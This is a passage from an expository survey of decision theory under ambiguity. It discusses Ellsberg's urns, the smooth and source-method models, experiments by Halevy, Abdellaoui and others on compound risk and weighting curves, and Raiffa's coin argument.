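Each cell shows the agent's probability for that state. A bet on red wins in two cells whichever urn she chooses. Yet she may prefer the bet that depends only on the row to the one that depends only on the column. Ergin and Gul call this issue preference, and Halevy notes that it resembles what Tversky and Wakker had called source preference. When the agent uses expected utility for each issue, the formula is the same as in the smooth model. Robert Nau's 2006 version also lets utility depend on the state.

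In the model of Cappelli and colleagues, an agent first finds the certainty equivalent of what she holds in each source of uncertainty, meaning the sure amount she finds equally good. She then combines these amounts into one value. This suits an investor who holds domestic and foreign shares and can value each holding on its own. It is less clear how to apply the procedure to a single bet that depends on the joint outcome of two sources.

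*Pure Risk* (Dillenberger and Lu, 2026) applies a similar formula to types of prize. In its example, someone values trips to Rome, New York and Barcelona at $3,000, $2,950 and $2,800. He is risk-neutral over money, so an even chance of $3,000 or $2,800 is worth $2,900 to him. But he prefers an even chance of Rome or Barcelona to a certain trip to New York. The model gives city trips their own utility curve, finds a certainty equivalent within each type of prize, and averages these using the known probability of each type. The paper shows that, outside some special cases, an observer can infer from an agent's choices which prizes the agent groups together. All the probabilities are known, so the theory concerns types of prize rather than sources of uncertainty.

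### Lotteries over lotteries, and the order of the stages

The choices of Ellsberg's typical respondent can be represented by assigning each bet a distribution over outcome distributions, but not by assigning each a single outcome distribution. If she thinks the unknown urn is equally likely to be 25% or 75% red, a bet on red from that urn gives her an even chance of holding either a 25% or a 75% chance of $100. A bet on red from the known urn is certain to give her a 50% chance. These two-stage lotteries differ, so an ordinary ranking of such lotteries can place one above the other. Evren (2024), in *Second-Order Representations*, calls an agent second-order probabilistically sophisticated if a single belief about the compositions turns every act into a two-stage lottery and her ranking of acts depends only on those lotteries.

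This property alone rules out very little. Evren cites his earlier result that, with money prizes, any rational agent who prefers more to less has some representation of this kind. The models rule out more only because they also restrict how the agent values two-stage lotteries.

In the smooth model, the order of the stages matters. Suppose the agent lets a fair coin decide whether she bets on red or on black from the unknown urn. If the toss belongs to the second stage, her chance of winning is 1/2 under either composition, so she values the plan as much as a bet on the known urn. If the toss comes before everything else, she then faces a bet on one colour, which she values the same as a known 0.467 chance of winning.

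Fixing the order also determines the value of a bet that the two balls, one from each urn, will match. The agent values an even chance of $100 at $45 when it comes from the known urn and $30 when it comes from the unknown one. The smooth model puts the unknown composition first. The chance of a match is 1/2 under every composition, so the bet is worth $45 to the agent.

The smooth model can also distinguish between the two bets on a slightly bent coin and an urn with one ball, to which the Choquet formula gave equal values. Suppose the agent considers the coin fair and thinks the ball is equally likely to be black or white, and that winning has a utility of 1 and losing −1. Bet I, which depends on the coin if the ball is black, has an expected utility of 0 for either colour of ball. Bet II has an expected utility of −1/2 if the ball is black and +1/2 if it is white. An agent with any strictly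 concave φ therefore prefers Bet I.

### Halevy's four urns

If people avoid the unknown urn because they fail to reduce a two-stage lottery, they should also fail to reduce two-stage lotteries with known chances. Halevy tested this at the University of British Columbia with four urns of ten balls each. The first held five red and five black balls, and the composition of the second was unknown. A ticket drawn at random, numbered from 0 to 10, would set the number of red balls in the third. The fourth would be all red or all black with equal probability.

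After reduction, every urn with known odds offers an even chance. The table shows the known chance of winning that two agents would value the same as a bet on each of these urns. The first is Segal's agent who squares her chances, and the second uses the smooth formula with a square root.

| Urn | Segal, squared chances | Smooth formula, square root |
|---|---|---|
| Five red, five black | 0.50 | 0.50 |
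| 0 to 10 red, equally likely | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| All red or all black | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Segal's agent doesn't mind whether all the risk lies in the first stage or in the second, so she likes the first and fourth urns equally. The other agent dislikes any spread in the composition, which is greatest in the fourth urn. Strictly, the smooth model doesn't predict the last column, because its φ applies to the agent's own beliefs about the composition, and she might still reduce the two stages to one when someone tells her the chances. In a later version by Kyoungwon Seo, the agent is averse to ambiguity only if she fails to reduce.

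Halevy asked 104 people to choose a colour for each urn and state the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. If a random offer was above that price, the person sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise they played it, so under standard assumptions they had no reason to exaggerate. He then repeated the experiment with 38 students, a prize ten times as large and more careful instructions.

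| Urn | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|
| Five red, five black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| Unknown | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| 0 to 10 red, equally likely | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| All red or all black | $0.95 | $7.74 |

Individual patterns of pricing matter more here than the averages. Across both experiments, 23 people gave all three urns with known odds the same price, as reduction requires, and 22 of them gave the unknown urn that price too. Of the 119 who did not reduce, only 6 priced the known and unknown urns equally. Seventeen of the 22 priced every urn at exactly half the prize. They may have calculated that value or just picked a convenient round number, but Halevy still found a strong association between reduction and equal pricing of the known and unknown urns after excluding them.

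Halevy then sorted the people who did not reduce compound lotteries by their prices for the three urns with known odds. Fifty-eight best fitted Segal's pattern and 58 the smooth one, but 47 of these 116 matched neither exactly, so he had to allow for error. As a check, he correlated two price differences, the unknown urn minus the first and the fourth minus the third. Segal's theory predicts a negative correlation and the smooth pattern a positive one. In the two experiments, the correlations were −0.62 and −0.77 in Segal's group and 0.45 and 0.59 in the other, so no single two-stage model describes both groups.

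Halevy and Feltkamp suggest that people care where a known risk lies because they are used to risks that come in bundles. Suppose someone draws two balls from an urn, replacing the first, and is paid for each correct guess. With the first urn, she has a 25% chance of winning twice and a 25% chance of winning nothing. With the fourth, both chances are 50%. The average winnings are the same, but a cautious person has good reason to prefer the first urn. She may keep preferring it out of habit when there is only one draw and the reason no longer applies.

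### A weaker link among engineers and actuaries

Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, ran a similar test in Paris with 115 students, 75 of them from an elite engineering school. The prize was €50 and the urns held two balls. A participant filled the unknown urn by blindly drawing two balls from a bag of 12 balls of undisclosed colours. One of the known two-stage lotteries copied this procedure with a bag whose contents were visible, which should have made any link with ambiguity easier to find.

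| | Vancouver, 142 people | Paris, 115 people |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced, neutral to ambiguity | 22 | 13 |
| Reduced, not neutral | 1 | 4 |
| Did not reduce, neutral to ambiguity | 6 | 17 |
| Did not reduce, not neutral | 113 | 81 |

Most of the Paris students who were neutral to ambiguity did not reduce compound lotteries, and almost a quarter of those who did reduce them were not neutral. These four students were all engineers averse to ambiguity. Better training in mathematics did not make students more neutral to ambiguity, since 20% of the engineers were neutral, compared with 37.5% of the others.

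Even the weaker link may be partly an artefact. Both classifications require exactly equal values, and both use the value of the ordinary urn with known odds. Someone who misstates that value will seem both to care about ambiguity and to be unable to reduce compound lotteries.

Aydogan and colleagues compared 84 actuaries at an international congress with 125 social science students. In one bet, the deck of cards was either 25% or 75% red, each with a known probability of 1/2. In another, the two possible decks were the same, but their probabilities were unknown. Both bets have two stages and require the same arithmetic, so the main difference between them is whether the first-stage chances are known. Both groups were averse to ambiguity, but the strong link between ambiguity aversion and attitudes to compound risk did not hold up among the actuaries. Aydogan and colleagues conclude that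 Ellsberg's choices in both groups are mainly caused by how people treat unknown probabilities. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports a similar contrast among students and policymakers. Most of them combined known chances into a single probability when these were simple enough, and the link with attitudes to ambiguity was much stronger when the second layer of uncertainty was subjective.

A more direct test is to teach people to reduce compound risks. Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, trained one group to do this and compared it with a control group. In the trained group, the correlation between ambiguity aversion and compound risk aversion was low and no longer significant. The researchers conclude that people dislike compound risk mainly because they cannot reduce it, whereas ambiguity aversion is unrelated to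 that inability. This is strong evidence against Segal's explanation, at least for most people, because if ambiguity aversion came from failing to reduce compound risks, the training should have removed much of it.

### Is it complexity that people dislike?

People might avoid the unknown urn because it is hard to think about. An urn of 100 balls has 101 possible compositions, and averaging over them is laborious. Armantier and Treich (2016) and Kovářík et al. (2016) linked ambiguity aversion to a dislike of complex risks, including risks whose probabilities people could work out. On this view, someone might believe that red has a probability of 1/2 in both urns and still value the bet that took more effort to evaluate less than the other.

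Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (2021) varied the size of the unknown urn and found that size affected both how much people preferred known odds and which unknown urns they liked best. Attitudes to ambiguity and complexity together helped explain the differences between people. Size is an imperfect measure of complexity, though, because adding balls also changes which chances of winning are possible.

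Jabarian and Lazarus, in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, used a bet in which ambiguity cannot lower the chance of winning. Two balls are drawn from an urn, with the first replaced before the second draw, and the bettor wins if their colours match. The chance is 1/2 for the known urn, which is half red. If a share r of the balls in the unknown urn are red, the chance is r² + (1 − r)², which is never below 1/2 and is 0.625 when r is 25% or 75%. Under both the maxmin rule and the smooth model, the unknown urn is therefore worth at least as much as the known one. But in a representative sample of 708 Americans, 55% avoided ambiguity even when this meant choosing a worse option. Jabarian and Lazarus found that neither misunderstanding nor suspicion was the main reason, and they attribute the choices to an aversion to the complexity that ambiguity creates.

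They estimate that this aversion explains about 43% of the variation in the two-ball problem and about 38% in Ellsberg's original one. Complexity therefore seems to matter a good deal in the general population, but most of the variation in Ellsberg's problem remains unexplained. It is also hard to explain the actuaries this way, since they still avoided ambiguity even though the arithmetic should have been easy for them.

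Complexity aversion may also stem from ambiguity aversion. In *Caution in the Face of Complexity*, de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues (2025) found that people undervalue options they find complex in tasks as different as updating beliefs, judging images and valuing compound risks. Within expected utility, neither risk aversion nor mistaken beliefs could explain this. The effect was larger when people were both more averse to ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense and less sure of their answers. De Clippel and colleagues suggest that a hard problem creates "internal ambiguity", because someone who can't work out what an option is worth is in much the same position as someone who doesn't know what is in an urn. If they are right, a correlation between the two attitudes doesn't show that ambiguity aversion is really complexity aversion, because a general caution about unknown values would also produce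 it.

### Recovering beliefs about the urn from choices

The smooth model represents beliefs and attitudes separately, but an observer sees only choices, and different combinations of beliefs and attitudes can lead to the same choice. The agent with the square root thought the unknown urn was 25% or 75% red and found a bet on it as good as a known 0.467 chance of winning. A second agent is less sure about the urn but also less averse to that uncertainty. She thinks the urn is all red or all black, with equal probability, and raises each expected utility to the power 0.91. She also finds the bet as good as a known 0.467 chance.

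A bet that pays $100 if more than half of the balls are red would distinguish the two agents. The first finds it as good as a known chance of 0.25, since she applies her square root to an even chance of utility 0 or 1. The second values it at 0.467, the same as a bet on drawing red. But Evren notes that preferences over such bets are hard to observe. An experimenter can settle a bet on the urn by counting the balls, but nobody could settle a bet on the true chance of rain tomorrow.

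Even when two agents have the same φ, bets on the draw may not reveal their beliefs. If φ(x) = 2x − x², for example, only the average and variance of the expected utilities matter. Suppose one agent thinks the urn is 25% or 75% red with equal probability, while another assigns probability 1/8 to no red balls, 3/4 to half red and 1/8 to all red. For both, the average share of red is 1/2 and the variance is 1/16, so if they value money alike they make identical choices among all bets on the colour of the ball. Evren distinguishes such agents by their reactions to news. If both learn that more than half of the balls are red, the first concludes that the share is 75% and the second becomes certain of drawing red, so they make different choices. The method assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which many people may not do.

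Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give a foundation for the case in which the agent believes that enough data would reveal the true probabilities. A long record of draws with replacement would reveal the urn's composition, and an experimenter could offer bets on such a record. A single draw would not be enough, because a red ball is possible under both compositions. Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, builds on this to recover the agent's beliefs separately from her attitude to ambiguity. In his setting, each state fits only one of the probability measures she considers possible, so the states can be grouped by measure. Small shifts of utility between states in the same group reveal her probabilities within that group. Shifts between groups reveal how likely she finds each measure and how much she dislikes ambiguity.

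Epstein's objection concerns the first stage. He imagined an agent who bets on the composition of one urn, which will be decided by a draw from another, partly unknown urn. Under the model, if she has one set of beliefs μ about the composition, she should treat these bets as an expected-utility maximiser would, yet she has the same reasons as before to dislike unknown odds. Klibanoff and colleagues replied, in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, that the model handles his examples naturally. It can if μ instead represents her beliefs about the contents of the other urn, and the draw from that urn belongs to the second stage. The model then predicts Ellsberg's pattern again. But the modeller has to know which odds the agent knows and which she doesn't, and the predictions depend on the answer.

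### Long shots and the size of the prize

A φ that is concave everywhere cannot produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose an urn of 100 balls has 20 balls in each of five colours, chosen from a list of ten, and the agent considers every set of five equally likely. Each colour then has either a 0% or a 20% chance of being drawn, which averages 10%. With a square-root φ, the agent values a bet on one colour the same as a bet with a known 5% chance of winning. But people who follow the pattern prefer an unlikely ambiguous gain to an equally likely gain whose probability is known.

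A curve that is convex for low utilities and concave for high ones can do better. For example, let φ(x) be 2x² up to 1/2 and 1 − 2(1 − x)² above it. With this curve, a bet on one colour is as good as a known chance of about 14%, and a bet on any nine colours is as good as a known chance of about 86%. These values have the right pattern for gains. For her to also avoid an even bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn, the curve would have to switch from convex to concave below 1/2.

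However, φ applies to expected utilities, not to likelihoods, so changing the prize can change the pattern. With a prize of half the utility, a bet on nine colours has an expected utility of 0.4 or 0.5, where the curve is convex. The bet is then as good as a known chance of about 91% of winning the smaller prize, so the agent now seeks ambiguity in a likely gain. To fit the pattern for losses, φ must also be concave just below zero and convex further down, so the whole curve has to switch between convex and concave three times.

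Stakes seem to affect ambiguity aversion. Ozbek cites an experiment by Baillon and Placido, who rejected the idea that it stays constant as people become better off and found signs that it falls. His own model allows both beliefs and attitudes to vary with how good an act is overall. But nothing in this evidence suggests that halving a prize makes people seek ambiguity in likely gains rather than avoid it.

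Two-stage lotteries with known probabilities show a similar dependence on likelihood. In a separate experiment with 94 students, Abdellaoui and colleagues measured how much less people would accept for a two-stage lottery than for a simple one with the same chance of winning €50. The average difference was €0.36 when the chance was 1/12, €1.20 when it was 1/2 and €2.23 when it was 11/12, although the trend was clear only among students who saw the two-stage lotteries first. The researchers interpret this as people being less sensitive to changes in probability when the risk has two stages. A curve applied to likelihoods can represent this directly, and its shape would not depend on the prize.

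## A separate weighting curve for each source

Suppose an agent gives red a probability of 1/2 in both of Ellsberg's urns, but weights this probability at 0.5 for the known urn and 0.4 for the unknown one. If the prize has a utility of 1, these weights are also the values of her bets on either colour, so she gives Ellsberg's typical answers. The Allais agent who squares her probabilities could not give these answers when she treated each bet as a single lottery, because she applied the same curve to every probability.

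In general, the weight of an event E from source S is

W(E) = w_S(P_S(E)).

P_S is the probability measure that describes her bets within the source. The source function w_S turns each probability into a weight, and rises from 0 for an impossible event to 1 for a certain one. A bet that pays x if E occurs and a smaller amount y otherwise is worth

w_S(P_S(E))u(x) + [1 − w_S(P_S(E))]u(y).

The utility function u is the same for every source. For acts with more than two outcomes, the usual version of the model applies w_S to the chance of getting each outcome or a better one, as the Allais agent did.

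These weights form a capacity with far fewer free numbers than a general one. A general capacity on ten states has 1,022 free numbers. If the ten states come from one source and are exchangeable, an event's weight depends only on how many states it contains, which leaves nine. Using a curve with two parameters reduces these to two.

### From Fellner to source theory

The economist William Fellner suggested distorting subjective probabilities in this way in 1961, in an article printed directly after Ellsberg's. In the 1990s, Amos Tversky and Craig Fox developed a related two-stage model, in which a person first judges how likely an event is and then transforms that judgment with the curve she uses for known chances. Her attitude to ambiguity therefore has to show up in the judgments, which need not add up as probabilities do.

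In *The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (2010), Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues instead infer additive probabilities from choices and let the weighting curve vary between sources. They call this the source method. Researchers used it to fit data for years before it had any axioms. Baillon and colleagues attribute the delay to most theorists considering Savage's framework too difficult to extend to ambiguity. In 2025, they published axioms that use that framework, under the name "source theory".

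### What a source must satisfy

The axioms assume an agent who can rank all acts and who values two-outcome bets using a utility function and a capacity. They also require each source to be finely divisible, as temperature is. The main theorem shows that a single probability measure and a single curve describe her choices within a source exactly when the source is equally preferred to itself, it is as insensitive as itself, and there is no infinite sequence of non-overlapping events that all matter to her and are all equally good to bet on.

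Comparing a source with itself sounds trivial, but the comparison covers different events from that source. It amounts to two conditions:

- If she finds bets on A and B equally good, she also finds bets against A and against B equally good.
- Suppose A₁ and A₂ cannot both occur, and neither can B₁ and B₂. If bets on A₁ and B₁ are equally good, and so are bets on "A₁ or A₂" and "B₁ or B₂", then bets on A₂ and B₂ are equally good.

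The second condition only has to hold over roughly the middle third of the range, so it can fail for events that are close to impossible or certain.

To see how these conditions lead to probabilities, suppose she finds a bet on a temperature below 15°C as good as a bet on one above 25°C. We add the range from 18°C to 20°C to both bets and ask whether they are still equally good. The losing event for the first bet is now 15–18°C or anything above 20°C, and the losing event for the second is anything below 18°C or 20–25°C.

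"Below 15°C" and the first losing event together cover everything outside 18–20°C, as do "above 25°C" and the second losing event. Bets on the two losing events are therefore equally good, by the second condition. By the first condition, bets against the two losing events are also equally good, and these are the two enlarged bets.

So adding the same separate event to two equally good bets keeps them equally good, and Baillon and colleagues prove the same for strict preferences. The typical choices in Ellsberg's three-colour urn violate this property. Within a source that has it, we can construct P_S from the agent's bets. To extend the result to acts with several outcomes, the theorem also assumes cumulative dominance, the condition that Sarin and Wakker used.

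### Preference and insensitivity

We can use matching probabilities to compare any source with known chances. Let m(p) be the known chance that the agent finds as good as an event with probability p from source S. If w is her weighting curve for known chances and w_S is her curve for S, then w(m(p)) = w_S(p).

By the earlier test for source preference, she prefers known chances to S exactly when m(p) + m(1 − p) ≤ 1 for every p. Insensitivity concerns how much an increase in probability matters at different points on the scale. S is more insensitive than known chances exactly when

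m(q) ≥ m(p + q) − m(p)

1 − m(1 − q) ≥ m(p + q) − m(p).

With q = 10% and p = 40%, the first line means that raising a probability from 0% to 10% matters at least as much as raising it from 40% to 50%. The second line means that raising it from 90% to 100% also matters at least as much as raising it from 40% to 50%.

The first inequality applies only if p + q is not too close to 1, and the second only if p is not too close to 0. Without these boundaries, the first 10% would have to matter exactly as much as the last 10%. That would exclude a pessimist who cares more about the last 10%, even if changes in the middle hardly matter to her. Baillon and colleagues suggest that boundaries at matching probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 are wide enough for most purposes.

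The same definitions work with any other source in place of known chances. Baillon and colleagues prove that two sources have the same source function if they are equally preferred and equally insensitive.

They treat source preference as a matter of motivation and insensitivity as a matter of understanding. Someone who is insensitive recognises that an event is neither impossible nor certain, but has trouble distinguishing the likelihoods in between. People have this trouble even when probabilities are known, and more so when they are unknown. In the α-maxmin model, widening the set of probability measures has a similar effect. But insensitivity also varies with cognitive ability, and the information available to a person cannot explain that variation.

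In Van Oosten and Wang's model, each ambiguous event can have its own matching probability. Source theory also restricts these probabilities by requiring two events from the same source to have the same matching probability if their subjective probabilities are equal.

For experiments, Abdellaoui and colleagues summarise a curve with two numbers. They fit a straight line to the weights, leaving out the impossible and certain events. If the line starts at c when p is 0 and ends at 1 − d when p is 1, the two indexes are

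insensitivity = c + d

pessimism = d − c.

For example, if c is 0.08 and d is 0.14, insensitivity is 0.22 and pessimism is 0.06. The line has a slope of 0.78, so raising the probability by ten percentage points raises the weight by only 0.078. The weights of an event and its complement sum to 0.94, which is 1 minus the pessimism index. For an agent who maximises expected utility, both indexes are 0.

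### Recovering a curve from choices

Abdellaoui and colleagues measured these curves for the temperature in Paris on a day about three months ahead. Their method does not require participants to state probabilities.

1. Find the temperature that splits the range in two. If a participant would rather win €1,000 when the temperature is above 18°C than below it, but would rather bet on below 24°C than above it, his dividing point lies between 18°C and 24°C. A choice at 21°C narrows the range, and so on until he is indifferent.
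2. Split each half in the same way to get four parts, and then split the two outermost parts again.
3. Test whether the parts are exchangeable. For example, the temperature that divides the two middle quarters should be the same one that divided the whole range. If the parts pass, the quarters have probability 1/4 each and the outermost parts 1/8.
4. Find the sure amount that he considers as good as €1,000 on a temperature below each dividing point.
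5. Estimate his utility for money from gambles with known 50–50 chances. Abdellaoui and colleagues assumed that u(x) = x^ρ and estimated ρ for each person.
6. Convert each sure amount into a weight. The bet is worth w_S(p)u(€1,000), so w_S(p) = (sure amount/1,000)^ρ.

The table gives a worked example for a hypothetical participant with a ρ of 0.75, the median among participants who had a chance of being paid for one of their choices.

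| Bet wins if temperature is below | Probability | Equally good sure amount | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15°C | 1/8 | €120 | 0.20 |
| 17°C | 1/4 | €190 | 0.29 |
| 20°C | 1/2 | €350 | 0.46 |
| 23°C | 3/4 | €530 | 0.62 |
| 25°C | 7/8 | €700 | 0.77 |

Another participant might expect a much hotter day, which would raise his dividing points but could leave his weights the same. So the procedure separates what people believe about a source from how willing they are to bet on it.

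The method also assumes that money has the same utility whatever the source of uncertainty. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, in *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, call testing this assumption the critical test for models that represent ambiguity through the weights of events. If a participant's utility for money differed between bets on known chances and bets on the weather, step 6 would wrongly attribute the difference to his source function.

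### Two urns with eight colours

Abdellaoui and colleagues first tested the method on 67 students with a version of Ellsberg's urns. The known urn held eight balls, each a different colour. The unknown urn also held eight balls in those colours, but some colours might appear several times and others not at all. The students valued €25 bets on one to seven colours.

The students valued bets on the same number of colours about equally, as exchangeability requires. Only one student clearly violated this, and excluding that student did not change the conclusions. Utility for money was nearly the same for both urns, with median powers of 1.05 and 1.09. The table shows some of the median weights.

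| Winning colours | Probability | Known urn | Unknown urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 2/8 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 4/8 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 6/8 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 7/8 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The unknown urn had significantly lower weights when more than half of the colours won, but not when half or fewer did. Pessimism and insensitivity together can fit this pattern. Both lower the weights of likely events, but they work in opposite directions for unlikely events and can cancel out. A fixed percentage discount for ambiguity can't fit it, because the discount would have to be about 13% for seven winning colours and zero for one.

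### A stock index and the weather

Natural sources are a harder test because exchangeability isn't guaranteed. In the other experiment, 62 students bet on the French stock index (the CAC40), the temperature in Paris, and the temperature in a remote country drawn at random for each student. Half of the students made only hypothetical choices. The other 31 knew that one student in that group would play one choice for real.

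Abdellaoui and colleagues tested exchangeability for each source in each group, six cases in all. They rejected it only for foreign temperature in the hypothetical group, and only marginally (p = 0.04). The beliefs about Paris temperature inferred from the choices closely matched records since 1900. Students overestimated the chance of large moves in the stock index, especially upwards.

The next table gives the two indexes for the group with real payment. I used the same straight-line fit to calculate the other columns, which give the weights for events of probability 1/8 and 7/8.

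| Source | Insensitivity | Pessimism | Weight at 1/8 | Weight at 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known chances | 0.30 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Paris temperature | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Stock index | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Foreign temperature | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Students were significantly more pessimistic about each natural source than about known chances. They avoided bets on foreign temperature at every probability, but avoided bets on Paris temperature only when they were likely to win. Insensitivity did not differ significantly between the sources.

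The evidence that natural sources differ from one another is weaker. When known chances are left out of the comparison, the weights differed significantly between sources only at a probability of 1/4. The hypothetical group showed no significant differences between sources. With about 30 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences, and could also have missed moderate violations of exchangeability.

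Students varied a great deal, but those who were more pessimistic about known chances also tended to be more pessimistic about a natural source (the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.86). A person's curve for one source is therefore a useful guide to their curve for another, though the two differ.

### One participant's curves

Subject 2 in the group with real payment thought hard about every question, and his interview took almost two hours. His fitted curves for the stock index and for known chances are

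w_S(p) = exp(−1.14(−ln p)^0.15)

w(p) = exp(−1.06(−ln p)^0.47).

To find his matching probabilities, we set w(m) equal to w_S(p) and solve for m. This gives

m(p) = exp(−1.17(−ln p)^0.32).

| Probability of the event | Weight, stock index | Weight, known chance | Matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

He treats a stock-index event that he considers 10% likely like a known 22% chance, so he seeks ambiguity in long shots. But he treats a 90% event like a known 57% chance, so he strongly avoids ambiguity when he is likely to win.

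The table shows both components. His matching probabilities for the 10% event and its complement sum to about 0.78, and those for two 50% events sum to about 0.71. Both sums are below 1, so he prefers known chances. He is also very insensitive to changes in probability away from 0 and 1. Raising the probability from 0.45 to 0.55 raises his matching probability by about 0.03, whereas raising it from 0 to 0.10 adds 0.22 and raising it from 0.90 to 1 adds 0.43. News about the stock market that raised his belief in an event from 10% to 90% would have only a modest effect on how he bets.

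He was more wary of some natural sources than others. His pessimism index was 0.13 for known chances and 0.12 for Paris temperature, but 0.30 for the stock index and 0.55 for foreign temperature. These figures are rough because each curve is based on only five weights, and his weights for the stock index did not always rise with probability.

### Why even bets can hide a difference

Ellsberg's two-urn problem tests the source function only at a probability of 1/2. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility with known chances, and her curve for the unknown urn is

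w_S(p) = √p / (√p + √(1 − p)).

Her weight for a 50% event is 0.50, so she is indifferent between the urns in Ellsberg's problem. But her weight is 0.25 for a 10% event and 0.75 for a 90% event, so she would rather bet on the unknown urn when a win is unlikely and on the known urn when a win is likely.

Her weights for any event and its complement sum to 1, so she has no source preference. But Baillon and colleagues would not call her neutral towards ambiguity, because she does not treat the urn's probabilities like known chances.

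This agent would have counted as neutral in Halevy's four-urn experiment, which used only even bets. In the experiment with natural sources, the real-payment group's weights differed significantly between sources at every probability tested except 1/2, so even bets alone would have shown no significant difference.

### Contests with other models

A flexible curve should fit past choices well, so a better test is whether the model predicts new ones. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2014) ran this test in *An experimental test of prospect theory for predicting choice under ambiguity*. Prospect theory, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Tversky, distinguishes gains from losses and weights probabilities with a curve. Applied to ambiguity using the source method, it predicted choices better than expected utility, Choquet expected utility, the maxmin rule, α-maxmin, and a rule that considers only the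 best case.

Peter Wakker helped to develop the source method, so he was testing his own model, but he used other researchers' data. According to *An Experimental Test of the Predictive Power of Dynamic Ambiguity Models* (Georgalos, 2019), John Hey and colleagues had collected the data for a 2010 study that favoured models with sets of probability measures. That study had not included this version of prospect theory.

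Georgalos ran a new experiment with 58 students at the University of York. A transparent machine called a Bingo Blower kept 4 blue, 6 pink and 10 yellow balls in constant motion, so students could see the colours but could not count the balls. In each of 60 questions, they divided tokens among the three colours, learned that one colour had not come up, and then divided their remaining tokens between the other two. Georgalos fitted each model to some of a student's answers and used it to predict the rest.

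Prospect theory predicted the students' choices best, with Choquet expected utility close behind. Models with sets of probability measures worked for only a few students. The study did not test the smooth model. Georgalos left out models that require people to stick to their original plans as they learn more, because students departed from their plans in at least 70% of the observed choices.

Baillon and colleagues count this result in favour of the source method, but the experiment used only one source, the Bingo Blower. The result supports applying a curve to subjective probabilities, but it isn't evidence about whether people need a different curve for each source.

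Baillon and colleagues also report that the source method fitted choices better than the smooth model in *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity* (2021), by Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt, Kemel and L'Haridon. Han Bleichrodt co-wrote both papers. Fitting existing data is also an easier test for a model than predicting new data.

Other model comparisons that Georgalos reviews produced different results. Hey and Pace found support for ordinary expected utility and vector expected utility. Ahn and colleagues found more support for models with sets of measures than for smooth ones, while Cubitt and colleagues found more support for the smooth model than for α-maxmin. These experiments used different tasks and compared different models, so no model has clearly performed best overall.

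*Measuring natural source dependence* (2024), by Emmanuel Kemel and Cédric Gutierrez, uses curves that match probabilities in one source with equally attractive probabilities in another. Baillon and colleagues later gave this procedure a theoretical basis by showing that such curves capture both source preference and insensitivity.

### Where the model does not apply

The model needs sources within which probabilities describe the agent's bets, and the colours in the three-colour urn do not form such a source. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest treating that urn as a combination of two sources, one that determines whether the ball is red and one that determines whether a ball that isn't red is black or yellow. But a bet on black then depends on both sources, and the source functions alone do not determine its weight.

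Even temperature may fail stricter tests than those in the 2010 paper, which used only bets on a single continuous range. Abdellaoui and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Baillon found that people tend to undervalue one continuous range compared with several separate ones. Someone might prefer a bet on "below 15°C or above 25°C" to a bet on "between 17°C and 23°C", even if her simpler choices imply that the two events are equally probable. A single weighting curve can't account for this preference, because it gives equally probable events the same weight.

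The 2025 axioms cover only gains, so they can represent someone who seeks ambiguity in unlikely gains and avoids it in likely ones, but not the fourfold pattern's predictions for losses. A researcher can still fit a separate curve for losses, but these axioms do not justify it.

The theory also uses one curve for all known chances. Baillon and colleagues accept this approximation to keep the model simple, and limit it to events and outcomes that provoke no particular emotion. The approximation fails for people who value a simple 50% chance more than a complicated lottery that reduces to 50%. We could treat complicated lotteries as another source with their own curve, but a matching probability would then depend on which kind of known chance we used to measure it.

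## Is it irrational to care about the source?

An agent who avoids the unknown urn can still rank every bet consistently, so her critics need an argument that she is irrational. They can't just appeal to Savage's axioms, because the dispute is about whether she ought to satisfy them. Instead, they try to show that her preferences, combined with an assumption that seems harmless, commit her to choices she would find hard to defend.

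### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in the same journal in 1961. Ellsberg reports that Raiffa's own intuitive choices violated the axioms, but that he felt guilty about this and went back to analyse the problem further. His argument uses a fair coin. Someone who has to bet on the unknown urn can toss the coin and bet on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. If a share r of the balls are red, her chance of winning is

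½r + ½(1 − r) = ½,

whatever r is. The argument against preferring the known urn then has three steps:

1. The coin plan has a chance of 1/2 under every composition, so it is as good as a bet on the known urn.
2. Once the coin has landed, she holds a bet on one colour. She likes the two colours equally, so the plan is also as good as a bet on red from the unknown urn.
3. A bet on red from the unknown urn is therefore as good as a bet on the known urn.

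In step 1, for each composition of the urn, the result depends on the coin, as if the toss came last. In step 2, for each side of the coin, the result depends on the urn, as if the toss came first. The argument therefore assumes that she is indifferent to the order of the toss and the draw. In either order, she wins if she gets heads and red or tails and black.

But both steps rely on the sure-thing principle, the axiom she already violates. Step 1 applies it across the colours of the ball. If the ball is red, the plan wins on heads, and if the ball is black, it wins on tails, which is just as likely. Step 2 applies it across the sides of the coin. The maxmin agent, who values a bet by its lowest expected utility, accepts step 1 but rejects step 2, because the coin hedges her bet only until it lands. An agent who always thinks of the coin as landing first accepts step 2 but rejects step 1.

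Raiffa also used the coin on the three-colour urn. The table shows which side of the coin wins under each of two plans, for each colour of ball.

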